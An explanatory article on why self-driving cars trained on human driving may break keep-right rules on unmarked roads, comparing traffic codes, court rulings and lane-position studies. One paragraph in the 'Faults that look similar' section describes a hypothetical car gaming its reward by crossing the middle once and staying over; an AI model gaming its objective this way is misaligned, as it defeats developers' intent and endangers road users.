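# Specification gaps in autonomous driving: traffic law, learned behaviour and lane position on unmarked roads

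## What is a specification gap in a self-driving car?

A specification gap is a difference between what a driving system must do and what its rules, training data or training objective make it do. Most of what a self-driving car must do comes from traffic law. Developers write some of the car's behaviour by hand and train the rest on recordings of people driving. Those people sometimes break the law, so a car that copies them faithfully can drive illegally even if it drives well by most people's standards.

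A self-driving car 1.8 m wide is travelling along a quiet two-way road that is 5.5 m wide and has no painted centre line or lane lines (an unmarked road). With nobody else in sight, it drives smoothly down the middle, as many people would. This usually breaks a keep-right rule, the legal duty to drive on, or near the edge of, the right side of the road. Countries that drive on the left have an equivalent keep-left rule.

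The car's lateral position, the distance from the right edge of the road to the centre of the car, measures the breach. The middle of the road is at 2.75 m. A car centred there extends from 1.85 m to 3.65 m, so half the car is on the wrong side, and an oncoming car of the same width would have 5 cm to spare. To stay wholly within the right half, the car needs a lateral position between 0.9 m and 1.85 m.

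The drive does not look like a failure, because the car hits nothing and its passengers have no reason to complain. Explaining what has gone wrong requires distinguishing between the written law, what the developers specified, and what the car does.

Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers, but *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) treats it as the source of most of the specification for autonomous cars too. It notes that a learner driver also has an instructor, who interprets the rules and watches for breaches. Software developers have to supply that interpretation themselves. In *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) distinguish "norm behavior", which is what legal, social and ethical needs require of a driver across all situations, including any contradictions, from "target behavior",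 which is what developers settle on for one particular scenario. For example, "keep right" is norm behaviour, while "on a 5.5 m unmarked road, hold 1.4 m" is target behaviour, and developers have to choose the 1.4 m figure.

Developers also specify a car's behaviour outside the requirements document, through any rules they program, the driving they choose as training data, the training objective and the tests they run before release. If no rule gives a lateral position for unmarked roads, the training data will determine it by default. The car in the middle of the road will pass tests that check only for collisions and harsh braking.

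### Modular and end-to-end systems

How a self-driving car sets its lateral position depends on its design. A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, often with hand-written rules in the planner. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (Tong, Ajanovic and Stettinger, 2020) describes the classical sequence, in which the system turns sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, plans a route, a manoeuvre and an exact path, and then converts the path into steering and motor commands. Engineers can put traffic rules directly into the planner. One method in the survey represents a speed limit or a ban on changing lanes as an obstacle in the space of possible paths, so that the planner avoids illegal manoeuvres. In a car like this, an engineer can check whether the code specifies a lateral position for unmarked roads and, if so, what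 it is.

In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data into planned motion. The simplest way to train it is imitation learning, in which developers collect recordings of human driving, called demonstrations, and train the network to reproduce the drivers' actions. The result is a learned policy, a function that turns what the car senses into a planned path or into steering and speed. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) points out that training minimises error in the situations the demonstrations cover, but on the road the policy's own small errors carry it into situations they don't cover, where the errors can compound.

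That weakness comes from bad copying, but a specification gap can remain even when a policy copies perfectly. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* that imitation objectives measure agreement with demonstrations, not compliance with traffic rules. Their experiment used data from CARLA, a driving simulator, and checks based on the UK Highway Code for speed, following distance and priority for other road users. A policy trained only on expert demonstrations had an overall pass rate of 92.9%. Further training with feedback from the rules raised the best version to 97.6%. The checks use the researchers' own numerical reading of the Code, and the pass rates do not show whether the policy failed because the experts broke the rules or because it copied them badly. Still, the policy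 evidently learned something from the rules that it had not learned from the demonstrations.

Leading developers now all describe large trained networks at the centre of their systems, but they differ in what they put around them. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla lists traffic rules among the things the network handles through "natural emergent properties of this learning", and says its way of planning does not fit traditional rules-based regulation. On Tesla's account, then, the network learns to drive legally largely by imitating good drivers. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, on why Tesla abandoned its older modular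 code: "codifying human values was really difficult."

One of Elluswamy's examples is similar to the unmarked-road case. In a post reported by the news site Teslarati and excerpted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he described the network learning when to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. People make that judgement sensibly every day, including on roads where keeping right is the legal default.

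Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its network end to end. However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that produces explicit representations of objects and road layout alongside its learned internal signals, which lets engineers check the model's work. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path fails. A keep-right rule would fit naturally in this layer, though Waymo does not list the laws it covers.

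Wayve, a British company, started from the opposite conviction. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts the hand-engineered systems that were usual in 2017 with machines that have the onboard intelligence to make their own decisions. Wayve's funding announcement, published by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, says the company's model learned from data spanning more than 70 countries. Driving habits and traffic codes vary between those countries, so the model has to learn which habits apply in each.

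The companies' approaches differ less than they may seem to. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, which can also be used for a system with separate modules. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" beside the main model. The important question for a keep-right rule is whether anything in the car or its training represents the rule explicitly.

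### The semantic gap

Safety engineers called part of this problem the semantic gap before end-to-end driving reached the market. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the difference between the implicit intentions for a system and the explicit specification used to build it. The paper gives three causes: surroundings too complex and changeable to describe in full, a system that is itself complex and hard to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. A human driver interprets the law on reaching an unmarked road, but the developers of a driverless car must interpret it in advance, for roads they may never have seen.

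Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty of specifying behaviour. Developers no longer have to write down what a network can learn, but they must now demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what they intended. On an unmarked road, they would have to notice that the car's lateral position needed checking.

The semantic gap is the difference between the intended behaviour and the written specification. The term "specification gap" also covers training data and objectives, because in a learned system these determine much of the behaviour that a written specification used to determine. A company may have "obey the keep-right rule" in its requirements document and still train a policy using data and objectives that don't teach it to follow that rule.

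### Four causes

The simplest cause is that nobody specified the rule. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, note that encoding a whole traffic code takes a lot of work, so researchers often start with a subset such as highway driving or basic intersections. A program written to keep a car in its highway lane doesn't specify where the car should drive on a road without lanes. The checks that Dagda and colleagues wrote have a similar limit, because a car at 2.75 m on an empty road, moving at a moderate speed, would pass all of them.

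A rule can also be too vague to implement. The Highway Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. To make this checkable, Dagda and colleagues set a speed threshold for each of four factors (road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility) and used the lowest as the limit. This is a reasonable interpretation, but it is not in the Code. Salem and colleagues object to such direct translation because it hides the developers' assumptions in the formula, where a later reviewer cannot trace them. A developer also has to choose a figure for "near the right edge" before a computer can apply the rule. At a lateral position of 0.9 m, the side of the example car is exactly on the edge of the road, and at 1.2 m it has 30 cm to spare.

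Requirements sometimes conflict. Suppose another car, also 1.8 m wide, is parked against the right edge of the example road. Passing it with half a metre of clearance takes a lateral position of 3.2 m, well over the middle. The self-driving car must keep right and avoid collisions, and it is supposed to reach its destination, but it cannot do all three. Burton and colleagues discuss a similar case on a marked road, where a driver crosses a solid line to get around an obstacle. Other drivers expect this, and a car that rigidly obeys the line may get hit from behind. One answer is a rulebook, which ranks driving rules by priority so that the car breaks the lower-ranked rule when two conflict. If the developer doesn't rank the rules, the specification has a gap even if no rule is missing.

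Finally, the data can contradict the rule. If the drivers in the demonstrations hold 2.6 m on roads like this one, training would count 2.6 m as correct and a lawful 1.4 m as an error of 1.2 m. More demonstrations from the same drivers would only make the policy break the law more consistently.

These causes can occur together. An end-to-end car that drives in the middle of the road probably has no explicit rule against doing so and plenty of training data that contradicts such a rule. A developer who addresses only one of these causes may see no change. For example, a keep-right rule in a requirements document has no effect on a network whose training never refers to it.

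### Faults that look similar

A car can break the law because it misreads the road, which is a perception error. On the example road, a car might mistake a line of tar near the left edge for a centre line and keep to the right of it. Burton and colleagues illustrate how fragile recognition can be with a network that might rate an object as a pedestrian with 83% probability in one video frame and 26% in the next, though a human would see no difference between the two. From outside, such errors are hard to tell from specification gaps. Fortune (2025) reported that a safety observer had to stop a Tesla robotaxi that was about to run a railway crossing as a locomotive approached. A passenger said the car "did not see that", which may be right, but a car that detected the train and planned badly would have looked the same from the passenger seat.

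A departure from a traffic rule is a deliberate product choice if the developer knows the rule and intends the car to break it. In its European application, for example, Tesla asks permission for its system to exceed the detected speed limit, in certain cases, to match surrounding traffic. Tesla supports the request with 708 European driving samples in which the system was over the limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases the system drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic.

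Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means exploiting a flaw in the objective. For example, a car that loses points each time it crosses the middle of the road might cross once and stay on the other side. Gaming requires a score that training can raise in a way the developers did not foresee. The imitating car at 2.6 m is not gaming its objective, because it is only copying the drivers it learned from.

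### Who answers for the breach

Driving down the middle of the road has different consequences depending on whether a person is supervising. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving under stated conditions, without a supervising driver. The engineering body SAE International grades both kinds of system on one scale in its standard J3016. According to Salem and colleagues' summary, the human is responsible for getting through traffic up to Level 2, and the system is responsible from Level 3. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over when the system reaches its limits.

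The automation level has little to do with how well the car drives. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2 and quotes J3016's statement that a level expresses the design intention for a feature. A very capable system therefore stays at Level 2 as long as its maker requires a driver to watch the road. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4, with nobody at the wheel, and Wayve and Uber plan a Level 4 service.

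In a Level 2 car at 2.75 m, the person in the driver's seat should notice and steer right. This can feel unfair. InsideEVs' *Woman Says Her Tesla Always Cuts Off People In Full Self-Drive Mode* describes an owner who complained that she was tired of being blamed for manoeuvres she had not chosen. Relying on the driver is also an unreliable safeguard on an unmarked road, because someone who usually drives in the middle will not see the car's position as a mistake.

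When a car has no driver, its developers take on the duty to get its lateral position right, though J3016 is only a classification and national law decides who pays a fine or compensates a victim. Burton and colleagues doubt that moral blame passes to the developers so easily. They argue that a person deserves blame only if they have control over the action and understand its likely consequences, and that the developers of a learned system may have too little of either. They add that negligent ignorance is no excuse, which seems to apply to a developer who trained a car on human driving and never measured where on the road those humans drove.

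## What does traffic law require on a road without lane markings?

Traffic codes do not specify in metres where a car should be positioned across the width of an unmarked road. German drivers must keep as far right as possible, while Californian drivers must generally keep to the right half of the road, so a car can comply with the Californian rule while breaking the German one.

Most keep-right rules are either half rules or edge rules, and some countries and states use both. A half rule, such as California's, requires drivers to stay in their own half of the road. An edge rule, such as Germany's, requires them to stay as close as practicable to the edge on their side.

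### Half rules and edge rules

Many national codes follow the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention. Article 10(3) requires drivers to keep near the edge of the carriageway (the part of the road that vehicles normally use) "to the extent permitted by circumstances". This means the edge on the driver's own side, so the article also covers countries that drive on the left. Under Article 12, drivers meeting oncoming traffic must leave enough room to the side and, if necessary, move close to the edge. Both duties are unchanged in a later consolidated text of the convention.

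The Convention binds states, not drivers. A state that joins must make its traffic rules conform in substance to the Convention, but it does not have to punish breaches.

Section 2(2) of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires drivers to keep as far right as possible, and not only when traffic is coming, when someone is overtaking them, at crests, in bends or where the view is poor. The wording is the same in Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), a regional authority's copy, and Verlag Heinrich Vogel's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), a publisher's edition with amendments up to December 2024. Article 3(1) of the Dutch traffic code, the RVV, says only that drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, in the official English translation, the Government of the Netherlands' *Road Traffic Signs and Regulations in the Netherlands*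 (2024).

Section 7(1) of the Austrian code, reproduced in the legal database JUSLINE as *§ 7 StVO 1960* (1960), requires drivers to keep as far right as they reasonably can, given the flow of traffic. It does not require them to go so far right that they endanger themselves, endanger or hinder others, or damage property. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1962), explained that a driver must use the right half of the road and also keep as far right as possible within it.

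In the United States, the half rule is more common. Section 21650 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to use the right half of the roadway, with some exceptions. Section 21660 of the code (2023) requires drivers who meet on a road without lanes to give each other at least half of the main travelled part "whenever possible". New York's similar rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Drive on right side of roadway; exceptions* (2014), applies only on roads of sufficient width.

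California has a different rule for mountain roads. Where no centre line is marked, section 21662 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers to keep as near the right-hand edge as is reasonably possible. The Arizona State Legislature's *Driving on mountain highways* requires the same on all mountain highways, with or without a centre line.

| Law | Duty | Exceptions and limits | Binds drivers? |
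|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Articles 10(3) and 12 | Edge rule; leave room when meeting | "Circumstances"; overtaking; turning | No, it binds states |
| Germany, StVO section 2(2) | Edge rule | None listed in the paragraph; courts interpret "possible" | Yes |
| Netherlands, RVV Article 3(1) | Edge rule | Overtaking; turning left; queues in several lanes | Yes |
| Austria, StVO section 7(1) | Edge rule | Reasonableness; traffic flow; safety; damage | Yes |
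| California, sections 21650 and 21660 | Half rule; give half when meeting | Overtaking; turning left; roadworks; one-way roads; insufficient width | Yes |
| California, section 21662 | Edge rule on mountain roads with no centre line | "Reasonably possible" | Yes |
| New York, section 1120 | Half rule | Insufficient width; overtaking; cyclists, pedestrians, animals and obstructions | Yes |

The codes also differ on whether an unmarked road has lanes. The Vienna Convention defines a lane as any strip wide enough for one moving line of motor vehicles, painted or not, so an unmarked 5.5 m road has two. The Dutch code defines a traffic lane by its markings, so the same road has none. If a developer's requirements document says "keep to your lane", that requirement therefore applies on this road under the Convention's definition but not under the Dutch one.

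### Applying the rules to the example road

On the 5.5 m example road, the half rule allows the 1.8 m car any lateral position up to 1.85 m, but the edge rule is stricter.

| Lateral position | Room to the right edge | Room to the middle | Half rule | Edge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m | 1.7 m | None (0.75 m over) | Broken | Broken |
| 1.7 m | 0.8 m | 0.15 m | Satisfied | Possibly broken |
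| 1.4 m | 0.5 m | 0.45 m | Satisfied | Probably satisfied |

The car at 1.7 m is the difficult case. It is entirely in its own half of the road, which satisfies section 21650. On an unmarked canyon road in California, section 21662 also applies, and the driver needs a reason for leaving 80 cm of road unused on the right. A self-driving car that operates across the state would have to determine which kind of road it is on.

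### How far from the edge is reasonable?

Nobody can drive with the wheels exactly on the edge of the road, so courts have had to decide how much space a driver may leave between the car and the edge. Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled the German approach in 1990. The Munich appeal court (OLG München) summarised and applied that judgment in *Möglichkeit eines Grundurteils bei Forderungsübergang* (2023).

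According to the 1990 judgment, "as far right as possible" is not a rigid rule. How far right a driver must keep depends on the place, the type and condition of the road, speed, visibility, oncoming traffic and other circumstances, and drivers have some latitude as long as their position is reasonable. On a road about 6 m wide, the judges accepted a distance of 50 cm between the car and the middle of the road, provided that no danger from the other side was recognisable at the time. If an oncoming driver keeps the same distance, the two cars pass with 1 m between them.

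In the Munich case, a man was riding a scooter downhill on a pass road 6.8 m wide when a motorcyclist coming uphill pulled out to overtake a car in a bend and hit him head-on. The motorcyclist and his insurer argued that the scooter rider should bear a quarter of the loss because he had not kept far enough right. His left side had been somewhere between 40 and 70 cm from the middle of the road. The court gave him the benefit of this uncertainty, found no breach and told the other side that their appeal had no prospect of success.

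In *Zum Schutzbereich des Rechtsfahrgebots* (2021), OLG München held that keeping right does not mean driving at the extreme edge of the road. A driver should usually leave between 0.5 m and 1 m on the right, in towns as well. The court also repeated that two oncoming vehicles may pass each other at a brisk speed only if they can keep at least 1 m apart, with half of that distance in each driver's half of the road.

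These figures do not quite fit on the example road. Half of the road is 2.75 m wide and the car takes up 1.8 m, which leaves 0.95 m to divide between the two sides. Leaving 0.5 m at the edge requires a lateral position of at least 1.4 m, while leaving 0.5 m to the middle requires at most 1.35 m. A developer has to give up 5 cm on one side or have the car slow down when it meets someone. Door mirrors leave even less room. In the 2021 case, the expert measured to the car's left mirror when estimating how far the car might have crossed the middle.

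Austrian judges have ruled on many more measured distances, and the collection of these rulings runs from OGH (1965) to 2021. Its basic principle is that drivers may leave a safety margin even where the law requires them to drive at the right-hand edge. The margin depends on the width and condition of the road and on the traffic. Neither a driver's inexperience nor an awkwardly built vehicle justifies a larger margin.

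Some of these rulings concern roads close to 5.5 m wide. In 1988 the court accepted 66 cm on a 5.7 m road. A terse note from 1979 gives 5.20 m and 1.67 m, apparently the widths of the road and the car, and allows up to 0.5 m at the edge. That car had 0.93 m to spare in its half, almost the same as the example car. The two rulings suggest that 1.4 m is safe and that something near 1.55 m might be accepted.

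Other rulings have limited relevance because they concern roads too narrow for a car 1.8 m wide to keep the stated distance from the edge and stay in its half. In 1975 the court found 1.2 m too much on a road exactly 5.5 m wide, where such a car would be 25 cm over the middle. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on where the car should be within its half. Ten years earlier the court had allowed 1.2 m on a 5.8 m road, where a car up to 1.7 m wide would still have fitted in its half. OGH (1959) allowed about 1 m on a 5 m road, which leaves only 1.5 m of the half for the car. Before using such distances in software for a modern car, a developer has to check whether they would put the car over the middle.

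The room left to the middle of the road explains much of the pattern in these rulings. In 1976 the court had no objection to a driver with 1.2 m on both sides. In 1983 it found a breach where the driver had left 1.3 m at the edge and apparently only 10 cm to the middle. A 1977 ruling in another OGH collection treated 1.5 m and 5 cm as a gross breach. A 2010 ruling stated the general principle that judges can tolerate a larger distance from the edge if enough room remains to the middle. The example car at 1.7 m, with 80 cm on one side and 15 cm on the other, would be hard to defend on that principle, and the 15 cm would also be well short of the German 50 cm.

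A driver who doesn't keep far enough to the right can be held partly liable for a collision, even without crossing the middle of the road. In *Anwendungsbereich des Zeichens 266* (2020), LG Kempten, a Bavarian court, split liability 60 to 40 after a collision on a winding road. One driver had taken a bus onto a road closed to vehicles of its length, and the other had failed to keep right within their own side.

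German judges do not apply the keep-right rule to every crash, however. In the 2021 Munich case, a driver turning right onto a road cut across the middle and collided with a car that had priority. The expert could not rule out that the car with priority was also 20 cm over the middle. The judges still held the turning driver fully liable, because the rule protects vehicles travelling along the road, not those joining it. All these German figures come from damages cases, where a judge asks whether a driver's position helped cause a particular crash. They are useful for choosing a target position, but they were not written as a specification.

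### When a driver may leave the right side

Every code allows overtaking. Under the Vienna Convention, drivers must first be sure they can return to the right without inconveniencing the people they overtake. The convention also forbids overtaking on a two-way road near the crest of a hill, and on bends with poor visibility, unless painted lanes separate the traffic. That exception never applies on an unmarked road. Section 21752 of the California Vehicle Code contains a broader ban. Drivers may not use the left side near a crest or curve where they cannot see far enough to do so safely, or within 100 feet (30 m) of any intersection or railway crossing.

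Left turns are another exception. Dutch drivers must move close to the middle of the road before turning left, and the Vienna Convention contains a similar duty. On the example road, this could justify a lateral position of 1.85 m, with the left side of the car exactly at the middle. Whether 1.85 m is right can therefore depend on the car's planned route, and a test based only on the road and the car's position would not account for that.

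Obstacles are harder to deal with, such as the parked car that forces the example car out to 3.2 m. New York's statute expressly allows a driver to go left of the centre when an obstruction makes it necessary, as long as the driver yields to oncoming vehicles. The Vienna Convention requires a driver whose way is blocked to slow down and, if necessary, stop for oncoming traffic.

California's list in section 21650 has no such exception. It covers roadworks and overtaking a vehicle "proceeding in the same direction", which a parked car is not. The list also covers roads of insufficient width, and a court could reasonably decide that the parked car leaves the road too narrow. A programmer who translated the list into code word for word, without that interpretation, would leave the self-driving car stuck behind the parked one.

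California's half rule does not apply on one-way roads, which have no oncoming traffic. The Vienna Convention lets countries drop the edge rule on certain one-way and multi-lane roads. An unmarked one-way street can look just like a two-way street, so a self-driving car may need a map or a sign to tell them apart.

Some exceptions to the keep-right rule do not appear in any list. Rijkswaterstaat's *Vraagbaak RVV 1990 en BABW*, a question-and-answer guide from the Dutch road authority, covers a road with a main carriageway and parallel service roads. The questioner points out that drivers who must keep as far right as possible would have to take the service road on the right, and asks whether the authority must put up signs to keep them on the main carriageway. The reply is that many exceptions to Article 3 are conceivable, and that in effect they determine what "as far as possible" means.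 A program that applied the rule literally might turn onto the service road, though hardly any human driver would.

### Roads too narrow for two cars

On a road 3.5 m wide, each half is 1.75 m wide, so the 1.8 m car does not fit in one half. Even with its right side on the edge of the road, it extends 5 cm past the middle. Two such cars need 3.6 m, so they cannot pass each other without leaving the road surface.

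California's Section 21650 exempts roads of insufficient width from the half rule, and New York's rule does not apply to them either. On such roads in the Californian mountains, drivers must sound the horn before any curve where something blocks the view within 200 feet (61 m). Under the Vienna Convention, when two cars meet on a mountain road or similar steep road, the driver going downhill should pull in unless the uphill driver has a passing place ahead. If one car has to reverse, it should be the downhill one unless the uphill driver can clearly reverse more easily.

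An edge rule still applies on a narrow road but makes less difference. With a 0.5 m gap between the car and the road edge, the car's centre is again 1.4 m from the edge, only 35 cm to the right of the middle of the road.

On narrow roads, speed matters more than position. German and Austrian drivers must drive there at "half sight", slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see, so that an oncoming driver doing the same can stop in the other half. Under OGH (1978), the duty applies where the view is poor and the road is so narrow that vehicles can scarcely meet safely. Judges consider whether the driver could have safely met a vehicle 2.5 m wide, the maximum allowed at the time of OGH (1993), regardless of what was actually coming.

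The example road seems just wide enough that this duty does not apply. A car 1.8 m wide and a lorry 2.5 m wide would leave 1.2 m of it free. In a 1969 ruling collected under OGH (1964), the court did not require half sight from the driver of a 1.65 m car on a 5.4 m road, where the same lorry would have left 1.25 m free. By contrast, OLG München's 2023 order describes a 2014 German case in which the driver of a 1.74 m car bore 30% of the liability solely for driving too fast for half sight, despite keeping 45 cm from the edge of the road. That road was 4.65 m wide, so the same lorry would have left only 41 cm free.

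### Why the duty applies on an empty road

In Germany and Austria, a driver may not keep to the middle of the road just because it is empty. In Germany, the words "not only" in section 2(2) extend the duty to keep right beyond the situations it lists. In Austria, the OGH (1972) ruled that drivers must keep as far right as possible even if doing otherwise would hinder or annoy nobody. An empty road can still affect how far right is reasonable, since the German test takes oncoming traffic into account, but it does not allow drivers to use the left half.

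The judges in the 2021 Munich case said the rule exists so that oncoming vehicles can pass each other safely and drivers can overtake. A car at 2.75 m on the example road leaves 1.85 m on each side, so another car 1.8 m wide could not realistically get past. At 1.4 m, it leaves 3.2 m on its left.

A driver may not know whether there is oncoming traffic. Suppose two cars approach a blind crest from opposite sides, each at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), and their drivers first see each other when the cars are 60 m apart. The gap closes at 33.3 m/s, so the drivers have 1.8 s before the cars meet.

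If both cars are at 2.6 m, each must move 1.2 m sideways to get back to 1.4 m. In a smooth manoeuvre, the driver steers right and then straightens up, so that the sideways acceleration follows one full sine wave with a peak of a. The car moves sideways by d = aT²/2π, where T is the time taken, so T = √(2πd/a). With d = 1.2 m and a = 2 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 1.9 s, which is too long even before adding reaction time.

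Each car could move less than the full 1.2 m. The cars overlap by 1.5 m, so they would just miss if each moved 0.75 m. That takes 1.5 s and leaves 0.3 s to react, less than most people need. Swerving twice as hard, at 4 m/s², would complete the full 1.2 m in 1.4 s and leave 0.4 s. A computer may react faster than that, but the person driving the other car will not. If that person had kept to 1.4 m, the overlap would be 30 cm and the self-driving car could clear it in 1 s. If both cars were at 1.4 m, they would pass 90 cm apart without steering.

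Drivers cannot rely on braking to avoid a collision either. With a reaction time of 1 s and hard braking at 7 m/s², each car needs about 36 m to stop, so the two together need 73 m, more than the 60 m their drivers can see. Yet each driver may have been obeying Article 19 of the Dutch code, which requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. That rule is enough for a stationary obstacle such as a fallen tree, but it is enough for an oncoming car only if the two cars are on separate sides of the road. Otherwise, both drivers would need to be able to stop within half the distance they can see, which on the same assumptions means driving at no more than about 53 km/h.

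Warning times this short do occur in real crashes. In the Munich scooter case, the motorcyclist could not have seen the scooter until 1.5 s before the collision. The case also shows that keeping right does not always prevent a collision. The court noted that the motorcyclist was so far over the middle that he would have hit the scooter even if its rider had been in the centre of his own half.

The calculation is a much weaker reason to keep right on a long, straight road. Drivers who see each other 300 m apart at the same speeds have 9 s to move over, which is ample. German and Austrian law still requires drivers to keep right there, however far ahead they can see.

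## Why would a car trained on human driving take the middle of the road?

A car trained by imitation will drive in the middle of an unmarked road if the people it learned from did. It can also end up over the middle when many of them kept right, because some training objectives average the positions of lawful and unlawful drivers, producing one that none of them chose. It is harder to establish how many people drive in the middle. Researchers have often measured how painted lines change drivers' lateral position, but the reviews that pool those measurements give the size of the shift, not the position itself.

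### Where people drive when there are no lines

*The effect of altered road markings on speed and lateral position* (Davidse, van Driel and Goldenbeld, 2004), written for the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, combined 201 comparisons of different road markings from 41 publications. The experiments ran from 1949 to 2000. Nearly all were on rural roads, and about half were in the United States. In most, observers or roadside devices recorded passing vehicles. The others used driving simulators or instrumented cars.

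| Change in markings | Comparisons (approx.) | Average shift | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line added to an unmarked road | 15 | 12 cm towards the edge | 19 cm towards the middle to 48 cm towards the edge |
| Edge line added to an unmarked road | 11 | 10 cm towards the edge | 15 cm towards the middle to 48 cm towards the edge |
| Edge line added to a road with a centre line | 43 | 1 cm towards the middle | 27 cm towards the middle to 35 cm towards the edge |
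| Centre line replaced by an edge line | 10 | 12 cm towards the middle | 42 cm towards the middle to 21 cm towards the edge |

Drivers moved towards the edge when a centre line was painted on an unmarked road, and towards the middle when edge lines replaced a centre line. Davidse and colleagues suggest that a centre line gives drivers a better sense of where they should drive, while an edge line gives them a better sense of where they can.

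The average shifts are small. Suppose a driver keeps to 1.7 m on the 5.5 m example road when it has a centre line, and drives 12 cm nearer the middle when it has none. That puts the driver at 1.82 m on the unmarked road, 3 cm inside the half rule's limit of 1.85 m. Even the largest shift in the first row, 48 cm, would only take this driver to 2.18 m. But a driver who started at 2.6 m on the unmarked road and moved 12 cm towards the edge after the line appeared would still be well over the middle. The shifts are consistent with both cases, so they cannot show how common it is to drive at 2.6 m.

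The statistics also need care because two people coded every experiment and the analysis kept both sets of codes, which doubled the apparent sample. Davidse and colleagues repeated the tests with one coder's data at a time, and the differences between types of marking remained significant. However, only 6% of the before-and-after studies observed a control road.

On minor Dutch rural roads without lines, some drivers tend to keep so far right that their right-hand wheels run off the road surface, which damages its edge and can lead to crashes. Two Dutch experiments tested edge lines as a remedy. They compared roads with continuous or broken edge lines to one road with no lines and another with only a broken centre line. Video recordings showed that vehicles kept nearer the middle on the roads with edge lines than on either of the others. In the second experiment, volunteers driving an instrumented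 car also kept nearer the middle when there were edge lines, especially in the dark. They could still pass oncoming vehicles safely.

This is the opposite of the average in the table, where an edge line on an unmarked road moved drivers outwards. Studies of edge lines often disagree. *The effects of an edgeline on speed and lateral position*, by van Driel, Davidse and van Maarseveen, covers 65 estimates, which range from a shift of 30 cm towards the middle to one of 35 cm towards the edge. Van Driel and colleagues found that the surroundings accounted for part of the difference. Edge lines moved drivers outwards where the road had wide shoulders, or trees or buildings beside it, and inwards where it had narrow shoulders or ran through open fields.

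A developer therefore cannot assume that drivers share one habit on all unmarked roads. Drivers on open Dutch farmland and in an American suburb may keep quite different lateral positions, and a policy trained on recordings of both will learn some mixture of them. The Austrian court rulings give exact distances for individual drivers, but most of these drivers had crashed. Drivers may plausibly keep a lateral position of 2.6 m on some quiet roads, but the pooled experiments don't show that this is typical.

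### Why drivers leave the right side

Human drivers have many reasons to keep away from the right-hand edge of the road. A pedestrian may be walking there, the verge may be soft, or a parked car's door may open. If a pedestrian takes up half a metre of the example road and the driver leaves a gap of 1 m, the car needs a lateral position of 2.4 m, which puts its left side 0.55 m over the middle. Traffic codes generally allow this while the driver is passing, provided the other side is clear.

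The driver is then supposed to return to the right. Moving from the 3.2 m needed to pass the parked car in the earlier example back to 1.4 m is a sideways shift of 1.8 m. With a gentle peak sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², the formula used for the blind crest gives 3.4 s, in which a car at 40 km/h travels about 37 m. Moving out again for the next parked car takes another 37 m. If the parked cars are less than about 75 m apart, a driver who steers this gently never reaches 1.4 m between them.

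Most people stay out until they have passed the last parked car instead of weaving like that, and some stay out for longer. A recording of their drive therefore shows the car in the middle of long stretches of empty road, where the last parked car may be 100 m behind it.

Bends provide another reason. Take a left-hand bend that turns through 60 degrees and has a radius of 50 m along the middle of the road. A driver who holds a lateral position of 1.4 m follows an arc with a radius of 51.35 m. A driver who enters at 1.4 m, drifts inwards by a distance w at the middle of the bend and returns to 1.4 m can follow a wider arc, with radius

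R = r + w / (1 − cos 30°),

where r is the radius of the bend at the innermost point the car's centre reaches. Drifting to the middle of the road means w = 1.35 m and r = 50 m, so R is 60 m. Sideways acceleration is speed squared divided by radius, so at the same speed the driver feels about 15% less of it. Drifting all the way to 4.1 m, which leaves half a metre to the left edge, gives a radius of 69 m and reduces the sideways acceleration by 25%. Cutting the corner is more comfortable, and a training process that rewards smooth driving will favour it for the same reason.

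Drivers may also move to the middle to see further ahead, although they gain less than they may think. In a right-hand bend of the same radius, with a hedge along the right edge, a driver whose eyes are 0.4 m to the left of the car's centre sees about 4 m further from a lateral position of 2.6 m than from 1.4 m. A car at 45 km/h covers that distance in 0.3 s. At 2.6 m, the car is also 0.75 m over the middle, in the path of anyone coming round the hedge. In a left-hand bend, keeping right gives the better view.

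Davidse and colleagues argue that a position nearer the middle is probably safer overall. A car far from the edge is less likely to run off the road, and on Dutch access roads it is also further from the cyclists who share the carriageway. They cite an earlier, rough comparison in which run-off-road crashes seemed more frequent than head-on collisions and caused more severe injuries. They concede that the effect of these shifts in position on safety is unknown, because the experiments they pooled did not record crashes.

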